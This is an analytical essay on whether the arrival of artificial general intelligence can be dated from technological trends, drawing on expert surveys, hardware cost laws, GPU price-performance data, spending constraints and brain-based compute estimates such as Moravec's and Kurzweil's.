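# Can the arrival of artificial general intelligence be forecast from technological trends alone?

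## Three kinds of forecast and what counts as AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. OpenAI and other companies say they aim to build it, and people have been predicting its arrival for more than half a century. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

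Some forecasters now extend measured trends, such as the price of computer chips, the amount of computation used to train an AI model, or models' test scores. Others poll experts or run forecasting contests. The resulting dates range from 2027 into the next century. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast the technology is moving, but also in large part because they are predicting different events. Technological trends bear much more directly on some of those events than on others.

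### Inputs, abilities and use

A forecast about AI can concern what goes into a system, what the system can do, or what people do with it.

The main input is compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A prediction of how many FLOP a dollar will buy in 2030, a measure of price-performance, is an input forecast. Anyone could check it against a price list and a chip's specifications without running an AI model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds quantitative models of AI progress, lists compute trends, capabilities and the date of AGI as separate forecasting subjects on its page *The future of AI*.

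A capability forecast predicts how well AI will perform on tests. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 judgements from experienced workers of AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, by 2030 the best models will succeed at most such tasks 88% to 97% of the time, at a quality that is just good enough. That forecast could come true even if no employer ever gave the tasks to AI.

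An adoption forecast predicts whether employers will actually hand tasks over to AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel forecasts that AI will assist 18% of US work hours by 2030. Checking this forecast requires surveying workers.

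A forecaster can be right about one of the three quantities and wrong about another. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describe a long causal chain between a gain in capability and its effect on society, and they think the early links are easier to predict. Their example is the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 essay on what 2026 would look like got the technology strikingly right and the social effects mostly wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a set of forecasts made in 2025, and his own were more accurate on adoption than on capability. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. His forecast that AI would assist with 12% of work tasks by 2027 still looks reasonable.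 One forecaster's results over a year or so are too little to overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's generalisation, but they are a reason not to assume that capability forecasts are reliable.

People can also disagree about one link of the chain while largely agreeing about another. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the survey. Ninety-one per cent of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, compared with 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the connection was very similar in strength. On unemployment at least, the two groups disagree far more about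 what AI will be able to do than about what would follow.

### What "alone" claims

The question of whether trends alone can date AGI changes with the trends one admits. A little arithmetic makes the difference visible. The compute that goes into training a model is the money spent multiplied by the calculation each dollar buys:

*C = S × P*

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less calculation. Multiplying physical compute by that gain, *A*, measured from some base year, gives what forecasters call effective compute:

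*E = S × P × A*

Suppose that AGI needed a thousand times the effective compute of today's largest training run, and that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much calculation as the year before, spending doubles, and methods become twice as efficient. These numbers are invented, and only the comparison between the rows matters.

| Trends admitted | Yearly growth | Years to a thousandfold rise | Left out |
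|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | 1.4 | 20.5 | Spending, methods, use |
| All compute, with spending | 2.8 | 6.7 | Methods, use |
| Every technical series | 5.6 | 4.0 | Use |

A forecaster who uses only price-performance, and says it is enough, is making the very strong claim that spending and methods either make no difference or follow the price of chips so closely that nobody needs to track them separately. In the example, ignoring spending and methods moves the forecast date by sixteen years.

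Including spending improves the forecast of how much compute there will be, but it also changes the kind of forecast, because investors decide how much to spend based partly on how many customers are paying for existing AI. Once spending counts as one of the trends, AGI's dependence on money is no longer an objection to forecasting from trends alone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, accepts investment as a real predictive signal on the grounds that investors are making informed bets with their own money. Even with spending included, forecasting from trends "alone" still assumes that new ideas need no separate forecast.

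In the broadest usage, "technological trends" include every technical measure, such as the efficiency of algorithms and models' test scores. "Alone" then excludes only the employers, customers and regulators who decide whether a system gets used. This version of the claim is the most modest, and its truth depends most on how AGI is defined. If the definition requires use in the economy, the claim is false whatever the trends show.

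### Tested ability and work done

Many definitions of AGI describe something a machine must be able to do. Scientific American gives the "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee. Metaculus is a website where a large community forecasts the answers to questions that have written rules for settling them. Its question about parity between human and machine intelligence uses exam problems in mathematics, physics and computer science. Definitions like these suit trend forecasting because test scores form a series that one can extend to the pass mark.

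In 2018, OpenAI instead defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this definition describes the state of the world, and that testing for it in a laboratory would be a category error. For example, a medical researcher's job includes running experiments on people. If society doesn't permit an AI system to do that, the system cannot outperform the researcher at the job, however able it is. Narayanan and Kapoor think virtually every occupation has similar obstacles. They add that the work counted as "most economically valuable" changes, because when AI makes a task cheap, the task loses economic value and people shift to work that AI does not yet do.

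Sarma and colleagues define AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI, as systems *capable* of performing most economically valuable work, but they say this definition stresses measurable task performance over economic transformation. OpenAI's wording can support either a capability forecast or something close to an adoption forecast, depending on whether "outperform" means "would do better if tried" or "does better in practice". A reader who sees a date for AGI attached to OpenAI's definition needs to know which meaning the forecaster intended, because hardware trends bear directly on capability but only distantly on adoption.

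### Every task and every occupation

Surveys of AI researchers show how much a question's wording can change the forecast date. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run several surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023, it asked about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and about "full automation of labor", the point at which every occupation could be fully automated.

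Half of the respondents to the tasks question estimated the number of years until the chance of such machines reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that the machines would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth probability curve to each of the 1,714 answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average crossed 50%. That year was 2047 for tasks, and Sarma and colleagues report that it was 2116 for occupations.

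Respondents dated full automation 69 years later than high-level machine intelligence, when it should come no later. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The tasks question carries the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and the occupations question concerns whether machines "could be built" to do the work. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording does not support that reading of the question. Respondents may still have added decades for adoption, perhaps because "occupation" made them think of employers, contracts and licences. But nobody asked them to, so the 69 years are not an estimate of how long adoption takes. The gap is better evidence that researchers' dates for distant events depend heavily on what a question leads them to imagine.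 Sarma and colleagues note that even with the definition fixed, a change in how the question is framed can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an open mathematics problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The researchers' forecast was far too late even though they shared a definition and the sample was large.

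### A date with conditions attached

LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, used a much more exact target. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for that wave as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is human performance in 2025, which fixes one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's moving target. Running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

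Under LEAP's definition, a system with the required abilities would not count as AGI if the laboratory that built it kept it for internal use. It has to be on sale, although nobody needs to buy it. Chip prices also matter because of the cost limit. A system with all the required abilities at fifty times the human cost would not qualify, but it could become AGI some years later through cheaper computing, without any gain in ability. LEAP's target therefore depends mostly on capability, but also on cost, and does not require adoption.

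The median expert gave 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median among superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, was 2047. These years assume that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, a condition that newspapers and blogs tend to omit. Both groups put the chance of that at 80%. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore nearer 40% (0.8 × 0.5). Their overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which a straight line between the published figures puts at about 2057, seven years after the headline date. This is approximate because the medians come from separate questions. The forecasts are also for when the panel agrees that AGI exists, which could be later than when the system first exists.

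Metaculus forecasters expect AGI much sooner. As of February 2026, they gave even odds of AGI by 2033, according to a table in *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Metaculus resolves its AGI questions by capability thresholds, some of which include robotics. A system could meet these thresholds without outperforming a strong professional in every office occupation, which helps explain the earlier date. This cannot explain the whole gap, because LEAP's definition does not require robotics. The two groups also contain different people, and Sarma and colleagues found that forecasters with similar training and the same data often reach very different dates even when they agree on definitions.

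Some forecasts give a date for AGI without saying what would count as AGI. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) makes predictions each year and publicly grades the previous year's. The last of this year's nine is simply "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether anyone will be able to grade that prediction, Lee (2026) finds that it is the only one of the nine with no criterion for success. Lee contrasts it with the dates of 2028 and 2030 given by members of the AI Futures Project, which are for something narrower than AGI, a system that can take over the coding at an AI laboratory. Lee thinks the most useful of the previous year's predictions was that AI agents would account for more than 5% of large retailers' online sales, because the number made it clear that the prediction had failed.

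### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Narayanan and Kapoor would say that better definitions cannot make forecasting AGI's arrival worthwhile. Their essay compares AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. They argue that AGI has neither property. No particular level of ability stands out as the threshold, and economic effects depend on new products, training, reorganisation and legal changes, which took decades for electricity and computing.

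They illustrate the lack of a threshold with o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. They imagine a much more competent version that always finds the right web page and can download and run any program it needs. It would play superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine. It would plausibly satisfy several definitions of AGI, but they expect it would still fail at many real jobs. Observers looking at different jobs would disagree about whether AGI had arrived, and no fact would settle the disagreement. People care about AGI because of its effects, they argue, but a definition has to name properties of the system, which only loosely predict those effects. Anyone who wants "AGI" to mark a turning point can therefore apply the term only in retrospect.

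The obvious reply is that a forecast can give a rough date without a precise threshold for AGI. Historians cannot name the year the Industrial Revolution began, but they agree it was after the fifteenth century. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* takes this approach to the 2023 survey of experts, merging the answers on tasks and occupations into one distribution. The merged distribution gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. Sarma and colleagues add that the dates have moved in the same direction whatever the definition. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. If the definitions had nothing in common, there would be little reason for the dates to move together.

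This reply rebuts the claim that AGI is too vague to be given a date, but the date it yields is very imprecise. A 55-year range is little use for planning a career or a power station. Movement in one direction also doesn't show that forecasts are becoming more accurate, since the same impressive products can sway every respondent at once. The movement is fairly recent, too. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040 to 2050 for high-level machine intelligence from a different group of experts, while AI Impacts' later surveys gave 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

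The vagueness matters more the further apart the candidate thresholds lie in time. If AI passes the exams, becomes able to do the jobs and then does them, all within a few years, it hardly matters which of these someone calls AGI, and one rough date will do for all three. If decades separate the exams from the jobs, a single date will mislead anyone who relies on it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades. They also argue that even a correct date would do little to help a business or a government decide what to do when the threshold was reached.

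## How far ahead computing hardware can be forecast

The cost of computing has fallen for about six decades, so hardware forecasters have a longer record to work from than anyone else in AI forecasting. Researchers have also tested how well such records predict the future, using dozens of technologies from aluminium to solar panels. Their results provide an estimate, rare in AI forecasting, of how quickly errors grow as forecasts extend further ahead.

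### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as an observation about the number of components on a silicon chip. According to *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, the number at first doubled every year and later every two years. Researchers now use the name more generally, for any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year:

*p(t) = p₀e^(μt)*

Here *p₀* is the starting cost, *t* is the number of years since then, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when costs fall.

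Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacture. It relates cost to cumulative production, *x*, the number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

*p = p₀x^ω*

In this formula, *p₀* is the cost of the first unit. If ω is −0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

If Moore's law is correct, forecasters can predict the price of chips from the date alone. If Wright's law is correct instead, they must also predict demand, because the price depends on how many chips people buy.

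Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such laws on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data available at some past date and checking it against what happened. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, and in every case they grew as the forecasts reached further ahead. From data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

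The two laws performed alike because production of most technologies also grows by a fairly steady percentage. Suppose cumulative production rises 40% a year and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The cost then falls about 10% a year, and it is impossible to tell from the prices alone which law is at work. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives the condition for the laws to match as μ = ω*r*, where *r* is the growth rate of cumulative production in logarithms. The laws give different forecasts only when *r* changes. If growth in cumulative production dropped to 10% a year, Wright's law would predict that the cost falls 3% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10%.

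The small lead of Wright's law is also less useful than it looks, because the hindcasts used actual later production, which a real forecaster would have to predict. It also isn't clear that production causes the improvement. Lafond and colleagues cite research in which technologies improved considerably before much production had accumulated, and they note that lower prices can themselves raise production by attracting more buyers. Whether production drives improvement in AI chips remains an open question. The answer makes little difference while sales keep growing smoothly, but it would matter a great deal if demand for AI collapsed.

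### How quickly the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat progress as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost, *y*, changes by a steady amount μ plus a random shock *n*:

*y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)*

In this model manufacturers don't make up for a bad year later, so the shocks accumulate. The forecaster also has to estimate μ from a limited record, and a small mistake in the yearly rate does more damage the longer the forecast runs. With *m* past yearly changes and a horizon of τ years, the variance of the error in the logarithm of the cost is roughly

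*K²(τ + τ²/m)*

where *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The accumulated shocks contribute τ, and the mistake in the estimated rate contributes τ²/*m*.

Farmer and Lafond's data on the cost of a transistor cover 38 years, or 37 yearly changes. The cost fell by an average of 0.50 a year in natural logarithms, which is about 39%, and *K* was 0.24. Five years ahead, the variance is 0.24² × (5 + 25/37) = 0.33, for a standard deviation of 0.57. Twenty years ahead it is 0.24² × (20 + 400/37) = 1.77, for a standard deviation of 1.33. Converting back from logarithms gives these forecasts:

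| Horizon | Median fall in cost | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, persistent shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12-fold | 4-fold to 37-fold | 3-fold to 53-fold |
| 20 years | 22,000-fold | 1,600-fold to 300,000-fold | 630-fold to 770,000-fold |

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making 6,391 hindcasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Shocks in consecutive years tend to go in the same direction, and the last column uses Farmer and Lafond's correction for this.

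A forecaster of AGI wants a date, and transistor costs fall so fast that even a range from 630-fold to 770,000-fold corresponds to a modest error in time. At 0.50 a year, the 20-year range is equivalent to about five years of progress in either direction if shocks are independent, and about seven if they are persistent. A forecast of when transistors will reach a given price could therefore be usable two decades ahead, provided the process stays the same.

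With a record of five yearly changes instead of 37, the variance of a 20-year forecast would be more than three times as large, even if the forecaster knew *K* exactly.

The test may also have made the forecasts look slightly too accurate. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the full record, among them nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than the hindcasts. Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, describes a comparison of expert forecasts with Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies, in which every method underestimated how fast costs would fall. The review also reports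 that Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014, and all the counts for the next four years fell within their predicted range. But four years is a short test, and transistor counts do not directly measure the calculation that AI developers pay for.

### What a dollar buys

Most AI developers get their compute from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. Nvidia makes most of them. How fast GPUs have improved per dollar depends on which chips and which kind of performance one measures. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measured speed separately for numbers stored in 16, 32 and 64 bits. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise, and AI can tolerate low precision. The paper also measured memory bandwidth, the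 rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processor. Epoch AI had earlier studied a broader set of GPUs, and has since estimated the performance of the AI chips that customers bought.

| What a dollar buys | Period | Yearly growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation, GPUs of all kinds | 2006–2021 | 33% | Epoch AI |
| Calculation, GPUs used for machine learning | 2006–2021 | 40% | Epoch AI |
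| 16-bit calculation, Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 41% | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| 32-bit calculation, the same GPUs | 2007–2025 | 31% | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Memory bandwidth, the same GPUs | 2007–2025 | 8% | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Performance of AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 49% | Epoch AI |

The growth rates for calculation cluster around the 1.5 times a year that forecasters often use, but small differences between them compound. Over ten years, growth of 31% a year gives a 15-fold improvement, while 49% gives 54-fold. Memory bandwidth per dollar would only double over the same period, which would limit any workload in which the processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

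The growth behind the 49% figure was also uneven. Epoch AI found growth of only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%, and three years of data are too few to tell whether the underlying rate has risen. Even so, the rate assumed a few years ago now looks low. In a 2020 model of AI timelines, the researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed that calculation per dollar would double every 2.5 years, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay series on hardware forecasting. Epoch AI's recent estimate is a doubling every 1.7 years.

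### Whether one trend line still makes sense

A forecaster who uses a single trend line for price-performance assumes that a calculation on one chip is about as useful as a calculation on another. Chip designs are diverging in ways that weaken this assumption. Groq and Cerebras, for example, build chips that keep their working memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor, so the bandwidth of separate memory, which limits GPUs, is little help in predicting how these chips will perform.

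The headline figures also describe a chip's maximum speed. The speed a developer gets depends on software, memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI has started to measure this for inference, the running of models after training. According to *Our latest work*, its list of recent findings, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so a forecaster who tracked only raw compute would have missed more than half of the increase.

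History offers some support for this objection. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes how processor speed followed Moore's law until about 2005 and then fell behind, even though manufacturers kept adding transistors. AI developers avoided the slowdown by switching to GPUs, a change that no one had reason to expect from the old trend. On this view, a trend is reliable within one era of chip design, but the shifts between eras matter most.

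A forecaster could instead forecast each design separately, with its own bottlenecks. That would describe the industry better but could easily predict worse, because it requires estimating more quantities from shorter records, and new designs have hardly any record. Nagy and colleagues had this problem with a law proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, which combines the effects of time and production. It fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that they removed it from the comparison. Farmer and Lafond's error estimates already include abrupt changes of trend, because the 53 technologies they studied went through several.

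An average weighted by spending also includes a new design as customers start to buy it. In the last quarter of 2025, Blackwell chips accounted for about 79% of the spending in Epoch AI's data. Google's TPU v6e, a chip built specifically for AI, offered about 2.6 times the performance per dollar of the average purchase. If every buyer had switched to it at once, the trend would have jumped ahead by about two and a half years. Both figures overstate the technical difference, because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin.

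A single trend line with a wide uncertainty band is still a reasonable way to forecast training compute over a decade, because a shift of two or three years matters little when the forecast is already uncertain by five or more. Forecasters need a separate series for the cost of running AI systems, which depends more on memory.

### Hardware improvement and spending

Cheaper calculation accounts for the smaller part of the growth in AI compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that calculation per dollar multiplies by about 1.5 each year and investment by about 2.5. Together these would multiply compute by 3.75 a year, close to the fourfold yearly growth of the largest training runs over the past decade. After ten years at these rates, a dollar would buy about 58 times as much calculation, and budgets would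 be about 9,500 times larger.

More recent figures follow the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and that training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of by July 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers have disclosed little since early 2025, so the trend since then is less certain.

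The evidence from Nagy, Farmer and their colleagues concerns the cost of a unit of technology, so it gives no reason to expect budgets to grow at a steady rate. Engineers have many small ways of improving a chip, and competition pushes them to keep finding more. But a budget grows because a board or a group of investors decides to enlarge it, usually in the hope of revenue from users, and they can change their minds within a quarter. Sarma and colleagues count compute trends among the inputs with real predictive value because they "follow from hardware economics". That is a good reason to trust the 1.5, but the 2.5 needs separate support.

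Such decisions can change the rate quickly. According to *Trends in AI*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An individual developer can also depart from the trend. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, probably because market pressure left no time for a larger run, Epoch AI thinks. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute still rose that year, from about $5 billion to $9 billion, so it had the money for a bigger model and apparently chose to spend it differently.

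A company can also get more compute by renting existing chips from another company. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre with the capacity of about 300,000 H100s (Nvidia's leading chip of 2023), along with part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. A forecaster could not have predicted from hardware trends that Anthropic was about to get that capacity.

### Power, packaging, memory and money

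Over the next year or two, a forecaster can learn more from factories and building sites than from any trend line, because chip makers cannot expand every part of production at the same speed. Epoch AI found that the first major bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025, was advanced packaging, the process that joins a processor to its memory with very dense wiring. It also found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and of high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor silicon. They could therefore take much more silicon from makers of phones and computers, but almost no more packaging or memory from other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of spending on chip components at the start of 2024 to 63% by the end of 2025.

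Shortages can even reverse the price trend temporarily. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, published in May 2026, reports that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year because demand grew faster than supply.

Electric power grows in steps because a one-gigawatt data centre, which draws enough power for about a million American homes, takes about two years to build. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and it expects to have a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow about 2.5 times a year from 2025 to 2027. If that rate continued, OpenAI alone would need nearly 190 gigawatts by the end of 2030, enough for more homes than the United States has.

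Data centres are slow to build, so their near-term capacity is unusually easy to forecast. The largest known data centre in November 2026 had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That is growth of about two and a half times in fourteen months, well short of fivefold a year. Developers have partly made up such differences by training for longer, and the length of leading runs has grown about 1.4 times a year. But Epoch AI estimates that runs beyond about nine months make little economic sense and that developers will reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, growth of 5 times a year would slow to about 3.6, unless developers compensated, for example by buying chips faster or spreading one run across several sites.

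Money is likely to be the limit after that. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output and 3% of US output. OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the industry for a time by taking a larger share of its compute. Together they had perhaps 15% to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. From then on they could grow only as fast as total production, and quadrupling each year would require total spending to more than double every year.

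Spending of a trillion dollars in 2027, growing 2.5 times a year, would reach about $16 trillion in 2030 and nearly $100 trillion in 2032, close to the whole world's present output. Epoch AI concludes that compute cannot keep growing at its recent pace unless AI greatly accelerates the economy. *Trends in AI* says that present trends "appear set to continue" through 2030. The two views differ partly because they cover different periods, but a forecast for the 2030s that simply extends the fivefold growth of training compute assumes the economic transformation that AGI is supposed to bring about.

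Earlier forecasters guessed at a ceiling on spending by comparing AI with national projects such as the Apollo programme. Cotra's model capped spending on a single training run at 1% of the largest country's output, and in 2018 Ryan Carey used a similar ceiling to estimate that the growth in spending would end within 3.5 to 10 years. The industry as a whole now spends well over 1% of American output, although no single run has come near that level. The exact ceiling is a guess about what investors and governments will tolerate, but its effect on the forecast is easier to calculate. A further hundredfold increase in training compute would take about three years at the recent rate of fivefold a year, and about eleven if budgets stopped growing and calculation only kept getting cheaper.

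## Turning hardware growth into a date for AGI

A forecast of compute becomes a forecast of AGI once someone decides how much compute AGI needs. After that the date is a matter of division. If *R* is the compute AGI requires, *C* is the compute available now and *g* is the factor by which compute grows each year, the wait in years is

*T = log₁₀(R/C) ÷ log₁₀(g)*

The first logarithm is the gap in powers of ten, and the second is the number of powers of ten that developers add each year. If AGI needs 10³⁰ FLOP, the gap from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 3.3 powers of ten. Closing the gap takes just under five years if compute grows by a factor of 5 each year, and almost nineteen if it grows by a factor of 1.5.

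The difficulty is that nobody knows *R* to within a factor of a thousand. Suppose the plausible values run from 10²⁷ to 10³³ FLOP, a range of six powers of ten. The forecast dates then span 34 years if compute grows 1.5 times a year (6 ÷ 0.176), and about 9 years if it grows 5 times a year (6 ÷ 0.699). A forecaster who counts only on cheaper chips, which give roughly the slower rate, therefore needs to know *R* much more precisely than one who also counts on growing budgets.

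Most estimates of *R* start from the human brain, the only system everyone agrees has general intelligence. Forecasters call this kind of outside reference an anchor.

### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early estimate. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it better than most of the brain. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second. Moravec knew from robot vision that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

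Moravec checked the estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. For chess alone, Deep Blue's specialized chips matched a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, 1/30 of the estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which would make the two figures agree. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and if Deep Blue had needed to be ten times faster to win, an efficiency of one third might have looked plausible too.

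To get a date, Moravec also had to decide what the computer could cost. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of the target, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to do what a person can do, so he looked for the year when the same power would cost about $1,000, which he put in the 2020s. His date therefore depended partly on an argument about what buyers would pay, even though his forecast is as close to a pure hardware forecast as any.

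Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) traces how his estimates changed. In 1974 he counted switching operations in the brain, got 10¹² a second, and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a computer in about ten years. In *Mind Children* (1988) he based the estimate on the retina, scaled up by the number of neurons, and got 10¹³. In 1998 he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. The estimated requirement rose a hundredfold in 24 years as the method changed.

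Moravec's hardware predictions were fairly accurate. In *Mind Children*, he predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and in 2004 Virginia Tech reached that speed by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. By 2023 a graphics card costing around $1,600 could perform roughly 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second, close to what he had predicted for a cheap machine. Neither computer brought human-level intelligence, and the AI systems that now rival experts run in data centres. Moravec himself expected intelligence to lag behind hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that machines with 10¹⁴ instructions per second would start rivalling people by 2050, some two decades after they became cheap.

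Moravec also had evidence that limited hardware had held AI back. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the machines available to AI researchers stayed near a million instructions per second because budgets shrank and the number of research groups grew, and progress was slow. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, and robots began driving long distances and programs began recognising speech. In an exchange published with the paper (Hanson and Moravec 1998), Robin Hanson pointed out that if progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, the field could speed up by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. Hanson meant this as a difficulty for Moravec's argument, but AI companies have since gone some way towards doing it.

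### Kurzweil, Legg and dates that look good

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method with a higher threshold. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated the brain's capacity at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. He also predicted in the book that by 2029 a machine would pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

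Kurzweil dates the Singularity, a point at which machine intelligence transforms civilisation, to 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his calculation. He projects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's purchases would then add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, which he takes to be the combined rate of all human brains. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 alone to buy that much computing power.

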